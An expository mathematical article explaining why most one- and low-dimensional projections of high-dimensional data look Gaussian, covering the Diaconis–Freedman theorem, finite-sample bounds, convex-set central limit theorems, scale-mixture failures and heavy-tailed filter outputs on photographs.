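# Why most projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian, and why projection pursuit looks for those that do not

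## What is a projection, and how is its distance from a Gaussian measured?

The projection of a data set onto a direction is the list of numbers giving how far each data point lies along that direction. People use projections to look at data with too many variables to plot. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) calls projection down to one or two dimensions a foundational tool of data analysis. A high-dimensional data set has infinitely many projections, so someone has to choose which ones to look at.

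Under fairly broad conditions, projecting data onto most directions gives a histogram close to the Gaussian bell curve, even when the data have a great deal of structure. Projection pursuit systematically searches for the rare exceptions. Making this precise requires a definition of "most" and a measure of "close".

### Points, directions and histograms

A data set of N points in d dimensions is a table with N rows and d columns, one row per observation and one column per measurement. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, gives an example from a toy experiment. Three cameras film a ball on a spring, each recording two coordinates of its position, so every frame yields six numbers. Ten minutes of film at 120 frames a second gives N = 72,000 points in d = 6 dimensions. The ball only moves back and forth along a line, but an experimenter who did not know this would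 struggle to see it in the six columns.

A direction is a vector u with d entries and length 1, which means that u₁² + … + u_d² = 1. To project a point x onto u, take the inner product of the two:

u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u_d x_d

In two dimensions, for example, the point (2, 2) has projection 2√2 onto the diagonal direction (√2/2, √2/2) and 0 onto the perpendicular direction. Projecting all N points onto a direction u gives N numbers, and a histogram that counts each point equally shows their distribution. The projection is a single column of the table if u lies along a coordinate axis, and otherwise combines several columns.

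A single histogram loses nearly all the information about the cloud, but the histograms for every direction together preserve all of it. This follows from the classical Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions with the same projection onto every direction are the same distribution. Forré (2026) proves the theorem in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, a set of notes on the mathematics of unmixing signals. The theorem implies that any non-Gaussian cloud has at least some non-Gaussian projections, but it doesn't help find them.

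### The Gaussian

The Gaussian, or normal, distribution has the density

f(x) = (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²))

where μ is the mean and σ² the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The formula contains no other unknowns, so anyone who knows the mean and variance of a Gaussian knows all of it: about 68% of the values fall within one standard deviation σ of the mean, about 95% within two, and so on for any other question.

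A variable that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as the standard Gaussian, but its histogram is two spikes. A measure of distance from the Gaussian therefore has to capture differences between distributions that have the same mean and variance.

Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. The sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. Conversely, by a theorem of Cramér that Forré also proves, if a sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian, then every one of the variables is Gaussian. So a sum of independent non-Gaussian variables is never exactly Gaussian, though it can be as close to Gaussian as one likes.

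### Covariance, principal components and whitening

To find the covariance of two columns, subtract each column's mean from its values, multiply the two results for each data point, and average these products over all the data points. The covariance is positive if the columns tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix C is the d × d table of these covariances, with the variances of the columns on its diagonal.

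The variance of the data along any direction u can be computed from C alone. It is the average of (u·x)² over the data, which equals the sum of u_i u_j C_ij over all pairs of columns i and j. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction with the largest variance, then the direction with the largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on until it has d directions. These are eigenvectors of C, which C stretches without turning. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) pictures the covariance matrix as an ellipsoid whose longest axis is the first principal component.

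The proof is short, and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives a version of it. Call the eigenvectors e₁, …, e_d and the variances along them λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The variance along u is then

λ₁(u·e₁)² + … + λ_d(u·e_d)²

and the squared terms add up to 1 because u has length 1. So the variance along u is a weighted average of the λ's, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Putting all the weight on λ₁, by choosing u = e₁, reaches that maximum.

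In the spring experiment, PCA should recover the line along which the ball moves, since the motion varies far more than the camera noise. Shlens acknowledges that this assumes the directions of large variance are the ones that matter. That assumption can easily fail, for example because variance depends on units. An experimenter who switches one camera from metres to millimetres will get different principal components from the same motion.

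Whitening gives the data the same variance in every direction. We first drop any direction with zero variance, to avoid dividing by zero later. Then we rotate the data so that the principal components become the coordinate axes, and divide each new coordinate by its standard deviation √λ_i. Every coordinate now has variance 1 and all the covariances are zero, so the variance along any unit vector u is u₁² + … + u_d² = 1. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it can no longer distinguish between them.

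If a whitened cloud is Gaussian, its projection onto every direction is the same Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. This is because its density in d dimensions is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + … + x_d²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the cloud does not change the density. No search could therefore find a direction that stands out.

Other data can have differently shaped projections in different directions, even after whitening. Whitening makes the covariance rotationally symmetric, but not in general the data themselves, although *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) describes whitened data as rotationally symmetric, like a sphere. For example, two independent fair coins with values ±1 produce the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), each with probability 1/4. These data are already white. Projected onto a side of the square, they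 give two spikes, at −1 and +1. Projected onto a diagonal, they give three, at −√2, 0 and √2, with half the probability at 0. Both projections have variance 1.

The square also shows a limit of whitening. If it is rotated by 45 degrees, the data are still white, but the two coordinates are no longer independent, because whenever one is non-zero, the other has to be zero. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains that, in general, whitening fixes the coordinates only up to a rotation, because being uncorrelated is a weaker property than being independent.

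### Excess kurtosis

With the mean at 0 and the variance at 1 in every direction, the next candidate is the third power of the projected values, which measures lopsidedness. It is zero for anything symmetric, so it cannot separate the coin from the Gaussian. The fourth power can. The excess kurtosis of a variable X with mean μ and variance σ² is

excess kurtosis = (average of (X − μ)⁴) / σ⁴ − 3

The first term equals 3 for a Gaussian, so subtracting 3 makes the measure zero. Dividing by σ⁴ makes the measure independent of units. For the fair coin, the fourth power is always 1, so the measure is 1 − 3 = −2, the lowest value any distribution can have.

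| Distribution | Average fourth power at variance 1 | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, ±1 | 1 | −2 |
| Uniform on an interval | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0 |
| Laplace (two exponential tails back to back) | 6 | 3 |
| Zero 99% of the time, otherwise ±a with equal odds | 100 | 97 |

The last row belongs to a family of variables that are non-zero with probability p, and then equal a or −a with equal probability. Their excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3, whatever the size of a. It is −2 at p = 1, which is the fair coin, and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

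Large positive excess kurtosis usually goes with occasional extreme observations, because kurtosis averages fourth powers. A value three standard deviations from the mean contributes 81 to that average, while a value half a standard deviation away contributes 1/16. But kurtosis is only loosely a measure of tail weight, as an example from Forré shows. If we draw from a uniform distribution on [−1, 1] 99.9% of the time and from a Laplace distribution the other 0.1%, the excess kurtosis is about −1, negative like the coin's, even though the density at x = 4 is about 310,000 times that of a Gaussian with the same variance.

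A variable can have zero excess kurtosis without being Gaussian. In the family above, this happens at p = 1/3, where the variable takes only three values. Some distributions also have tails so heavy that the average fourth power is infinite, so they have no finite kurtosis. Despite these limits, kurtosis is a useful measure of distance from the Gaussian because it behaves simply when variables are added.

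### Why sums lose their kurtosis

The minus 3 looks like mere bookkeeping until one adds two variables together. Define the fourth cumulant of X, written κ₄(X), as the average of (X − μ)⁴ minus 3σ⁴. Excess kurtosis is κ₄ divided by σ⁴. Now let X and Y be independent, with mean zero and variances σ² and τ². Expand (X + Y)⁴ and average. The terms that contain a lone X or a lone Y vanish, which leaves

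average of (X + Y)⁴ = average of X⁴ + 6σ²τ² + average of Y⁴

The variance of the sum is σ² + τ², and three times its square is 3σ⁴ + 6σ²τ² + 3τ⁴. Subtract, and the cross terms cancel:

κ₄(X + Y) = κ₄(X) + κ₄(Y)

The fourth cumulant of a mean-zero variable X is E[X⁴] − 3(E[X²])². Fourth cumulants of independent variables add, because the cross terms cancel, which happens only when the coefficient is 3. Multiplying a variable by w multiplies its fourth cumulant by w⁴ and its variance by w².

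The formula for weighted sums follows in two lines. Let S = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + …, where the X's are independent and share the same variance σ² and the same excess kurtosis K, so that each has fourth cumulant Kσ⁴. Then S has fourth cumulant Kσ⁴ · Σwᵢ⁴ and variance σ² · Σwᵢ². Divide the cumulant by the squared variance, and σ drops out:

**excess kurtosis of S = K · Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)²**

With 100 weights, each set to 1, the numerator is 100 and the denominator is 100² = 10,000, so the sum's excess kurtosis is K/100. The sum of 100 Laplace variables, each with excess kurtosis 3, has excess kurtosis 0.03. For 100 fair coin flips, each with excess kurtosis −2, the sum has −0.02. Either histogram would be hard to tell from a bell curve by eye.

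How much kurtosis the sum keeps depends more on how evenly the weights are spread than on the number of variables. If one of the 100 weights is raised to 10 and the other ninety-nine stay at 1, the fraction becomes 10,099/39,601, or about a quarter, so the sum keeps about as much kurtosis as a sum of four equal terms would. If only one weight is nonzero, the fraction is 1 and the sum keeps all the kurtosis.

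All of this depends on the variables being independent, as the square of coin flips shows. Along its diagonal the weights are equal, so the formula gives an excess kurtosis of −2 × 1/2 = −1, which matches a direct calculation from the three spikes. The two coordinates of the rotated square are uncorrelated and each have excess kurtosis −1, so the formula would give −0.5 for their equally weighted sum. But that sum is one of the original coins, whose excess kurtosis is −2. Adding uncorrelated variables can therefore move the result away from the Gaussian if the variables are dependent.

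### Random directions and chosen ones

A projection is a weighted sum of the columns, with the entries of u as weights. Because the squares of these weights add up to 1, the formula for the projection's excess kurtosis simplifies to K · Σuᵢ⁴ when the d columns are independent and have equal variance and the same excess kurtosis K. For a given K, the result depends on how u was chosen.

A random direction is a unit vector drawn uniformly from the sphere, independently of the data. Dividing a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers by its length gives such a direction, because the vector's distribution is the same in every direction. *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data* (2013) uses the same uniform distribution to define "most", so a property holds for most directions if the directions that have it cover nearly all of the sphere.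 The data need not be random. In *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009), the data points are fixed vectors and only the direction is random.

Some directions are chosen using the data, such as the first principal component or the direction with the largest excess kurtosis, and results about most directions do not carry over to these. Consider data with 100 columns, each an independent fair coin. Projecting onto the direction that weights all the columns equally gives an excess kurtosis of −0.02, while projecting onto any of the 100 coordinate axes gives −2 and a histogram of two spikes. The axes take up no area on the sphere, so a random draw will practically never land on one, but an analyst who searches for the least Gaussian histogram is looking for those axes. With a limited number of data points, some directions will also look non-Gaussian by chance, and a search, unlike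 a random draw, picks out the most extreme of them.

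## Why do most projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian?

Summing independent columns brings their kurtosis closer to that of a Gaussian, which explains why some projections look Gaussian. But the columns of a real data set are seldom independent. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be bright together. Projections of such data often look Gaussian too, for reasons that have more to do with geometry than with independence.

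### The theorem of Diaconis and Freedman

Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that most projections are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions. Their theorem for one-dimensional projections, as *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* restates it, concerns N fixed points x₁, …, x_N in d dimensions. Imagine a sequence of data sets in which N and d both grow without limit, and suppose there is a number σ² > 0 for which two conditions hold for every ε > 0:

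- Length condition: the fraction of points with | |x_j|² − σ²d | > εd tends to zero.
- Angle condition: the fraction of the N² pairs with |x_j·x_k| > εd tends to zero.

The projection of the data onto a random direction u converges "weakly in probability" to the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². This means that for any fixed tolerance, the share of directions whose histogram differs from the bell curve by more than that tolerance shrinks to zero.

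Under the length condition, nearly all the points lie at a distance of about σ√d from the origin. The angle condition then makes nearly all pairs of points nearly orthogonal, since the cosine of the angle between two points at that distance is about x_j·x_k / (σ²d). Far more than d vectors can be nearly orthogonal in d dimensions, although only d can be exactly orthogonal. For example, the 2^d corners of a cube centred on the origin satisfy the condition, and at d = 100 fewer than 1 in 200 pairs of corners have a cosine above 0.3 or below −0.3.

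Whitened data satisfy the angle condition. The average of (x_j·x_k)² over all pairs of centred data points equals λ₁² + … + λ_d², where the λ's are the variances along the principal components. In whitened data every λ is 1, so this average is d and a typical inner product is about √d in size. The squared lengths also average d, so a typical cosine is around 1/√d. After whitening, an analyst therefore only has to check whether the points have similar lengths.

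Data can meet both conditions and still have structure. Suppose a data set has 100 independent columns. The first is a fair coin with values ±1, and the other 99 are standard Gaussians. The points form two perfectly separated clusters. But a typical random direction gives the coin a weight of about 0.1, so the histogram of the projection is the sum of two bell curves with centres 0.2 apart and standard deviations of almost 1. Its excess kurtosis is −2 × 0.1⁴ = −0.0002. Nobody would spot the clusters in that histogram, so a Gaussian projection is very weak evidence that a data set has no clusters.

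### The proof

A short proof uses the characteristic function, which encodes a distribution as a function of a number t. For the projection onto u it is

φ_u(t) = (1/N) · Σ_j exp(i t u·x_j)

where i is the square root of −1. Each term is a point on the unit circle at the angle t(u·x_j), and φ_u(t) is the average position of these points. The characteristic function determines the distribution, and if it converges at every t to that of a Gaussian, the distribution converges to that Gaussian. The Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ² has the characteristic function exp(−σ²t²/2). So the task is to show that φ_u(t) is close to exp(−σ²t²/2) for most u.

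For a fixed point x and a unit vector u drawn uniformly at random in d dimensions, all directions are equally likely, so the projection u·x has the same distribution as |x|u₁, where u₁ is the first entry of u. When d is large, u₁ is approximately Gaussian with variance 1/d. This is because dividing a vector g of d independent standard Gaussians by its length gives a random direction. The squared length |g|² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so for large d the length is nearly always close to √d, and u₁ is close to g₁/√d. According to *Projections of probability distributions* (Meckes, 2011), Émile Borel gave the first rigorous proof that u₁ is approximately Gaussian in 1906.

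The average of exp(i t u·x) over directions is therefore about exp(−t²|x|²/(2d)). By the length condition, |x_j|²/d is close to σ² for nearly all the data points. The exceptions do little harm, because every term in the sum has size 1 and a vanishing fraction of them can only shift the average by a vanishing amount. So the average of φ_u(t) over directions converges to exp(−σ²t²/2). (If the lengths varied, the limit would instead be a scale mixture of Gaussians.)

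This still doesn't determine what the projection looks like in any particular direction. Suppose all N data points were copies of one point of length σ√d. The length condition would hold, and the average over directions would be Gaussian. But each projection would be a single spike, and only the spike's position would follow a Gaussian distribution as u varies. The angle condition rules out such data.

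To use it, compute how much φ_u(t) varies from one direction to another. Its variance is the average of |φ_u(t)|² minus the squared size of its average. Multiplying φ_u(t) by its complex conjugate gives a sum over pairs:

|φ_u(t)|² = (1/N²) · Σ_j Σ_k exp(i t u·(x_j − x_k))

Each term has the same form as before, with x_j − x_k in place of x, so its average over directions is about exp(−t²|x_j − x_k|²/(2d)). The squared distance between the points is

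|x_j − x_k|² = |x_j|² + |x_k|² − 2x_j·x_k

which is close to 2σ²d for nearly all pairs, because the two lengths contribute σ²d each and the inner product is negligible. (The exceptions include the N pairs of a point with itself, which is why N has to grow.) The average of |φ_u(t)|² therefore converges to exp(−σ²t²). This is exactly the square of exp(−σ²t²/2), so the variance converges to zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity with a tiny variance is rarely far from its mean, so φ_u(t) is close to exp(−σ²t²/2) for most directions.

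### Geometry in place of independence

The ordinary central limit theorem also gives Gaussian projections when the columns of a data set are independent. A sum of independent random variables is nearly Gaussian if no single term dominates, so the theorem covers any specific direction with well-spread weights, such as the one that weights every column equally. The theorem of Diaconis and Freedman does not require independent columns, but it covers only most directions and does not identify which ones.

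Klartag's *A Central Limit Theorem for Convex Sets* contrasts two examples. If points fill the cube [−√3, √3]^d uniformly, the coordinates are independent, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies. If they fill a ball of radius √(d+2) uniformly, each coordinate still has mean 0 and variance 1, but the coordinates are dependent, because a large value of one leaves less room for the others. The ball's projections are close to Gaussian anyway, as James Clerk Maxwell had already observed.

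The two theorems can differ on which directions give Gaussian-looking projections. Take the corners of a cross-polytope, the 2d points that lie on the coordinate axes at distance √d from the origin, two on each axis. The data are white, all the lengths are equal, and any two points are orthogonal unless they lie on the same axis. But the coordinates are strongly dependent, because whenever one is non-zero, all the others are zero. Projecting onto u gives the values ±√d·u_i, so the shape of the histogram depends on the entries of u. For a random direction, those entries look like draws from a Gaussian, but if the weights are equal, every projected value is +1 or −1 and the histogram has two spikes.

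Compare this with the cube of independent fair coins, whose projection onto u has excess kurtosis −2 · Σu_i⁴. For a random direction we need the average of u_i⁴, which follows from writing g = |g|u again. The length of g is independent of its direction, so the average of g₁⁴, which is 3, equals the average of |g|⁴ times the average of u₁⁴. The average of |g|⁴ is its squared mean plus its variance, with |g|² as the variable, or d² + 2d. So u₁⁴ averages 3/(d(d+2)), and the d entries together give

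average excess kurtosis = −2 · d · 3/(d(d+2)) = −6/(d+2)

At d = 100 this is about −0.06, and it typically varies by only about 0.01 between random directions. The projection onto the equal-weight direction is even closer to Gaussian, because random weights are less even.

| Direction, at d = 100 | Excess kurtosis, cube corners | Excess kurtosis, cross-polytope corners |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate axis | −2 | 97 |
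| Equal weights | −0.02 | −2 |
| Random, on average | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The values in the last row agree because the average of (u·x)⁴ over directions u depends only on the length of x. For any point x, this average is 3|x|⁴/(d(d+2)). Any white cloud whose points all have length √d therefore has the same average excess kurtosis, −6/(d+2).

### Bounds for a finite data set

*Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, by the mathematician Elizabeth Meckes, gives explicit bounds on how far the projections are from Gaussian for fixed N and d. An analyst with 100 columns can't get this from a limit theorem. The bounds depend on two numbers, A and B. If σ²d is the average squared length of the points, A is an upper limit on the average of | |x_j|²/σ² − d |, so it measures how much the lengths vary. B is an upper limit on the average of (u·x_j)² in every direction u, and it can be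 1 for whitened data.

Meckes compares distributions through test functions. Take a function f whose largest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1, average it over the projected data, and subtract its average under the Gaussian with variance σ². For any one such f, the probability that a random direction gives a gap larger than ε is at most

√(π/2) · exp(−(d − 1)ε² / (32B))

provided ε is larger than both 2π√B/√(d−1) and 2(A+2)/(d−1). The proof follows the same two steps as the argument with characteristic functions, but replaces Chebyshev's inequality with a stronger tool. Lévy's lemma states that a function on a high-dimensional sphere that changes slowly with direction is close to its median almost everywhere, with exceptions that become exponentially rare as d grows.

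If the data are whitened and the points have similar lengths, the bound guarantees that at most 5.5% of directions have a gap above 0.1 when d = 10,000. At d = 100,000, the share is below one in a trillion. But at d = 100, the smallest ε the bound allows is 0.63, which is too large to be of much use. The cube already has nearly Gaussian projections at that dimension, so the bound is far too loose for this example.

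To compare whole distributions, one takes the largest gap over all the test functions, called the bounded-Lipschitz distance. Meckes bounds the probability that this distance exceeds ε by

(48√(πB) / ε^(3/2)) · exp(−(d − 1)ε⁵ / (589,824 B²))

again with conditions on ε. The constants here are hopeless in practice. For whitened data and ε = 0.1, the expression only drops below 1, and so only becomes informative, once d passes about 470 billion. Meckes makes no claim that the result is sharp. Its value lies in the exponential dependence on d, and in showing that this holds for actual finite data sets. The number of points enters through B, which is at least σ²d/N, so N must be much larger than √d for the bound to be useful as d grows.

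Meckes also suggests that a sharp version of the theorem could help identify projections that are Gaussian for a specific reason, such as the measured quantity itself being Gaussian. If a theorem gave the exact distance from Gaussian expected for a random projection, a projection much closer to Gaussian than that would merit further investigation. The existing bounds are too loose for this test.

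They do imply a lower limit on how long it takes to find a non-Gaussian projection by luck. If each random direction succeeds with probability at most q, the expected number of tries is at least 1/q. Inserting the bound above gives an expected wait of at least

(c·ε^(3/2)/√B) · exp(c′(d − 1)ε⁵/B²)

where c and c′ are positive constants. The wait thus grows exponentially with the dimension, for fixed ε and B.

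For the cube, projections onto directions within 45 degrees of a coordinate axis have an excess kurtosis of at most −0.5, which is clearly non-Gaussian. At d = 100, the probability that a random direction lies this close to any of the 100 axes is about 1 in 70 trillion. A computer that tried a million directions a second would take a little over two years on average to find one. At d = 200 it would take more than a quadrillion years, so projection pursuit uses optimisation instead of trying random directions.

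### Projections onto planes and larger subspaces

Analysts often plot two projections against each other, and they can use more. A random projection onto k dimensions uses k directions at right angles to one another, with every such set of directions equally likely. If k equals d, the number of dimensions in the data, the projection only rotates the data and preserves all of its structure. So if the data are not Gaussian, most projections must stop looking Gaussian somewhere between k = 1 and k = d.

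Meckes first addressed this in *Approximation of projections of random vectors*. Its abstract claims Gaussian projections for k up to a small multiple of log d, but Meckes later corrected this: the proof only works if k grows more slowly than √(log d). The 2011 paper improves the result to

k < 2 log d / log log d

with natural logarithms. It assumes that the average of (u·x)² is at most 1 in every direction and that the squared lengths typically vary by no more than a multiple of √d. Under these assumptions, if k stays below a fixed fraction of the threshold, most k-dimensional projections approach a Gaussian as d grows.

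The cross-polytope shows that this threshold can't be raised in general. Its 2d corners project to 2d points, which are too few to fill k dimensions. A ball of radius 1 around any one of these points contains at most about (e/k)^(k/2) of the probability of a standard k-dimensional Gaussian, ignoring a smaller factor, so the balls around all of them contain at most about 2d·(e/k)^(k/2). This bound tends to zero as d grows if k exceeds 2 log d / log log d by a fixed factor. All of the data then lie inside balls that contain almost none of the Gaussian, whichever subspace was chosen.

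The threshold grows very slowly with d. The formula gives about 7 at d = 1,000 and between 10 and 11 at d = 1,000,000, though these values are only rough guides because the theorem concerns the limit of large d. Histograms (k = 1) and scatter plots (k = 2) are below the threshold in both cases.

### Convex sets and thin shells

The theorems so far assume that the points have similar lengths, but this assumption is unnecessary for one large class of distributions. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, as a cube or a ball does. Klartag proved that if the data are white and fill a convex set uniformly, most projections are close to Gaussian when d is large. The same holds for white data with any log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm is concave, such as the Gaussian or Laplace density.

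The proof uses a principle that Klartag traces to Sudakov and to Diaconis and Freedman. For white data, most projections are approximately Gaussian if and only if |x|/√d is close to 1 for most points, which means that most of the data lies in a spherical shell of radius √d and much smaller width. This is the length condition with σ² = 1.

Convex sets do not obviously have this property, since a cube's corners are much further from its centre than its faces are. Klartag first projects the set onto a random subspace of moderately many dimensions, k. The projected density is still log-concave and, with high probability, nearly the same in every direction. The amount of data at radius r is then proportional to the density there times r^(k−1), because the surface area of a sphere in k dimensions grows as r^(k−1). The area grows quickly with r while the density falls, and because the density is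 log-concave, their product has a narrow peak. Nearly all of the projected data therefore lie close to a sphere. Projecting them again, onto far fewer dimensions, gives a distribution close to a Gaussian, as Maxwell had observed.

In the first version of the theorem, the bound on the distance from the Gaussian shrinks slowly, like √(log log d / log d) up to a constant. That expression is still 0.44 at d = 1,000,000. Klartag, in *Power-law estimates for the central limit theorem for convex sets*, improved the bound to d^(−κ) for some fixed κ > 0, and also showed that k can grow like a power of d for convex sets, well beyond the threshold for general data. The corners of the cross-polytope do not contradict this, because a finite set of separate points is not convex.

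How thin the shell is remained open for much longer. Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, proved that every white log-concave distribution satisfies

variance of |x|² ≤ C·d

where C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution or on d. It follows that the average of (|x| − √d)² is also at most a constant, so the shell keeps a bounded width while its radius grows like √d. Mathematicians had known this statement as the thin-shell conjecture. Klartag's original proof allowed a width of order √d/log d, and a series of later papers brought this down to d^(1/4) and eventually to log log d. *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025), a survey of the techniques involved, also treats the conjecture as resolved and reviews the new proof.

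No better dependence on d is possible. The variance of |x|² is 2d for a standard Gaussian and 4d/5 for the solid cube. In both cases, as Klartag and Lehec point out, |x|² is a sum of d independent squares. Log-concave data can have strongly dependent coordinates, but the lengths of the data points vary by no more than a constant multiple of what independence would give.

The bound has a direct consequence for kurtosis. Write V for the variance of |x|². In white data |x|² averages d, so |x|⁴ averages d² + V, and averaging (u·x)⁴ over directions as before gives

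average excess kurtosis = 3(V − 2d) / (d(d+2))

The cube corners have V = 0, which recovers −6/(d+2), and the Gaussian has V = 2d, which gives zero. If V is at most C·d, the average excess kurtosis over directions differs from zero by at most a constant divided by d. This shows how closely kurtosis depends on the spread of lengths, but it doesn't by itself make each projection Gaussian, because positive and negative values can cancel in the average.

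Many data sets are not log-concave. A log-concave density has a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially, so it cannot describe separated clusters or very heavy tails. The clusters in the earlier example, with one coin and 99 Gaussian columns, don't stop most projections from looking Gaussian, because all the points still have similar lengths. But if half the points in a data set are much longer than the other half, the points do not lie near a thin shell, even after whitening.

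## When do random projections fail to look Gaussian?

Suppose we multiply each point in a d-dimensional standard Gaussian cloud by its own random factor r, where r² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Half the points end up about 0.71√d from the origin and the other half about 1.22√d. The data are still white, but no projection is Gaussian, however large d is.

The projection of a point onto a unit vector u is r(u·g), where g is the original Gaussian point. Since u·g is a standard Gaussian number for every u, the histogram in every direction is the same equal mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, with variances 0.5 and 1.5. This is a scale mixture of Gaussians, a distribution produced by drawing a variance at random and then drawing from a Gaussian with that variance. It has a sharper peak and longer tails than a single Gaussian with variance 1.

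### The kurtosis that every direction shares

Write E for an average over the data. Since r is independent of g, the projection has variance E r² and average fourth power 3·E r⁴, where the 3 comes from the Gaussian. Dividing the second by the square of the first and subtracting 3 gives

excess kurtosis = 3·E r⁴/(E r²)² − 3 = **3·Var(r²)/(E r²)²**

because Var(r²) = E r⁴ − (E r²)². In the example r² has mean 1 and variance 0.25, so the excess kurtosis is 0.75 in every direction.

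The dimension d doesn't appear in the formula, so adding columns doesn't make the projections more Gaussian. The columns are uncorrelated but share the factor r, so an equally weighted sum of 100 of them still has an excess kurtosis of 0.75. If the columns were independent, it would be 0.0075. The formula also can't give a negative number, so variation in length always makes the tails heavier. Even if only 1% of the points are about three times as long as the rest (r² = 10 instead of 1), the excess kurtosis is about 2 in every direction.

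### Why the conditions are necessary

For a general data set, r is |x|/√d, the scaled length of a point x. Diaconis and Freedman showed that similar lengths and nearly orthogonal pairs are sufficient for most projections to look Gaussian. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, proved that these conditions are also necessary. More generally, they showed that most projections approach one common distribution as d grows if and only if the distribution of r² approaches a limit and x·x′/d tends to zero for independently drawn points x and x′. The common distribution is then a scale mixture of Gaussians, with r² as the random variance. It is a single Gaussian only if r² is the same for nearly all points.

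To see why the angles matter, suppose we project two independently drawn points onto the same random direction. If nearly every direction gives the same histogram, the two values must behave like independent draws from it, because the direction gives no information about either value. But for any two fixed points x and x′, the projections are approximately jointly Gaussian with covariance x·x′/d, so the two values are dependent unless that covariance is negligible for nearly all pairs. The lengths matter because different distributions of r² produce different mixtures of Gaussians, so if the lengths vary, the result cannot be a single Gaussian.

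Points can have very different lengths even when the columns are independent. In an example from Dümbgen and Zerial, each of d independent columns equals √d with probability λ/d and is otherwise zero. A point's r² is then its number of non-zero entries, which approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. With λ = 1, about 37% of the points have only zero entries. These points sit at the origin, so every projection has a spike at zero. The formula gives an excess kurtosis of 3/λ, which is 3 here. The central limit theorem fails because each sum has only a few non-zero terms, even if d is a million.

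### A bound for finite dimensions

Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012), in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, bounded the distance from the scale mixture in finite dimensions, assuming only that the data have mean zero and finite variances. They counted the share of the data that falls in a ball, which for a one-dimensional projection is just an interval. For almost all random projections onto k dimensions, this share differs from the mixture's share by at most about

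(ecc · k²/d)^(1/4)

for every ball at once, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The coefficient of eccentricity, ecc, equals λ_max/σ_ε² in the theorem. (The paper's introduction leaves out the square.) Here λ_max is the largest variance in any direction, and σ_ε is a length scale that all but a small fraction ε of the points reach.

Averaged over all random projections, the share of data in a ball is exactly the mixture's share, so the proof must show that the share changes little from one projection to another. A large λ_max makes this harder because tilting the direction slightly can move many points in or out of the ball. Very short points also make it harder because they land close together near zero, where a small change in a ball's radius can add or remove many of them.

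If the data are white and all the points have the same length, the eccentricity is 1, and with k = 1 and d = 10,000 the expression equals 0.1. An eccentricity of 100 raises it to 0.32, which is a weak guarantee even before including the omitted constants.

Dasgupta and colleagues also projected real data: images of handwritten 1s, word counts from Reuters articles about Canada, and acoustic measurements of the spoken sound "s". Most random two-dimensional projections looked like scale mixtures of Gaussians, while projections onto the top two principal components appeared to have other shapes. These results show that the effect isn't confined to artificial examples, though they rest on scatter plots judged by eye, and each data set contained only one kind of object.

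### When a few directions hold most of the variance

Points of equal length can still have non-Gaussian projections. The earlier data set with one fair coin and 99 standard Gaussian columns had two clusters, which a random projection hid. Suppose the coin's values are ±20 instead of ±1. All the points still have nearly the same length, with r² close to 5. But a typical random direction gives the coin a weight of about 0.1, which puts the cluster centres at about −2 and +2, while each cluster has a standard deviation of only about 1. The two humps are easy to see, and they appear in about 6 in 10 random directions.

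This time the angles cause the failure, because the coin's column accounts for 80% of the total variance and two points in the same cluster therefore have a cosine of about 0.8. The eccentricity is about 80 in only 100 dimensions, so the bound is useless. Dasgupta and colleagues give two well-separated clusters as an example of this failure and suggest applying the theorem to each cluster separately.

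A useful check is the effective number of dimensions,

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

where the λ's are the variances along the principal components. It equals d for whitened data and 1 if all the variance lies in one direction. If the points are centred and have similar lengths, a typical cosine between two of them is about one over its square root. For the two clusters it is 1.6, although the table has 100 columns. Dümbgen and Zerial give a matching result for independent columns with different variances, in any rotated coordinate system: the largest variance must become a negligible share of d. They also require the squared length of the mean to be negligible compared with d, which centring the data ensures.

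When one direction dominates, a random projection mostly shows the shape of the data along that direction. In the example, the projection's excess kurtosis is typically about −1.3. Much the same can happen in language models, where a few coordinates of the activations (the numbers a network computes at one layer) are often far larger than the rest. Whitening removes this dominance, but it also shrinks the coin back to ±1, so the clusters vanish from most projections again. An analyst should therefore look at the leading principal components before whitening.

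### Heavy tails in photographs

Some projections of photographs have heavy tails, and researchers argued for a long time about what those tails mean. A linear filter multiplies each pixel in a small patch of an image by a weight and adds the results, so its outputs over many patches are a projection of the data. From the 1980s onwards, researchers noticed that filters resembling neurons in the visual cortex had very heavy-tailed outputs on natural scenes. This seemed to support the idea that the brain looks for sparse features, which are usually absent but strong when present. Blais, Intrator and colleagues (1998) describe competing explanations for the tails, including edges in the images and the way their spatial frequencies line up.

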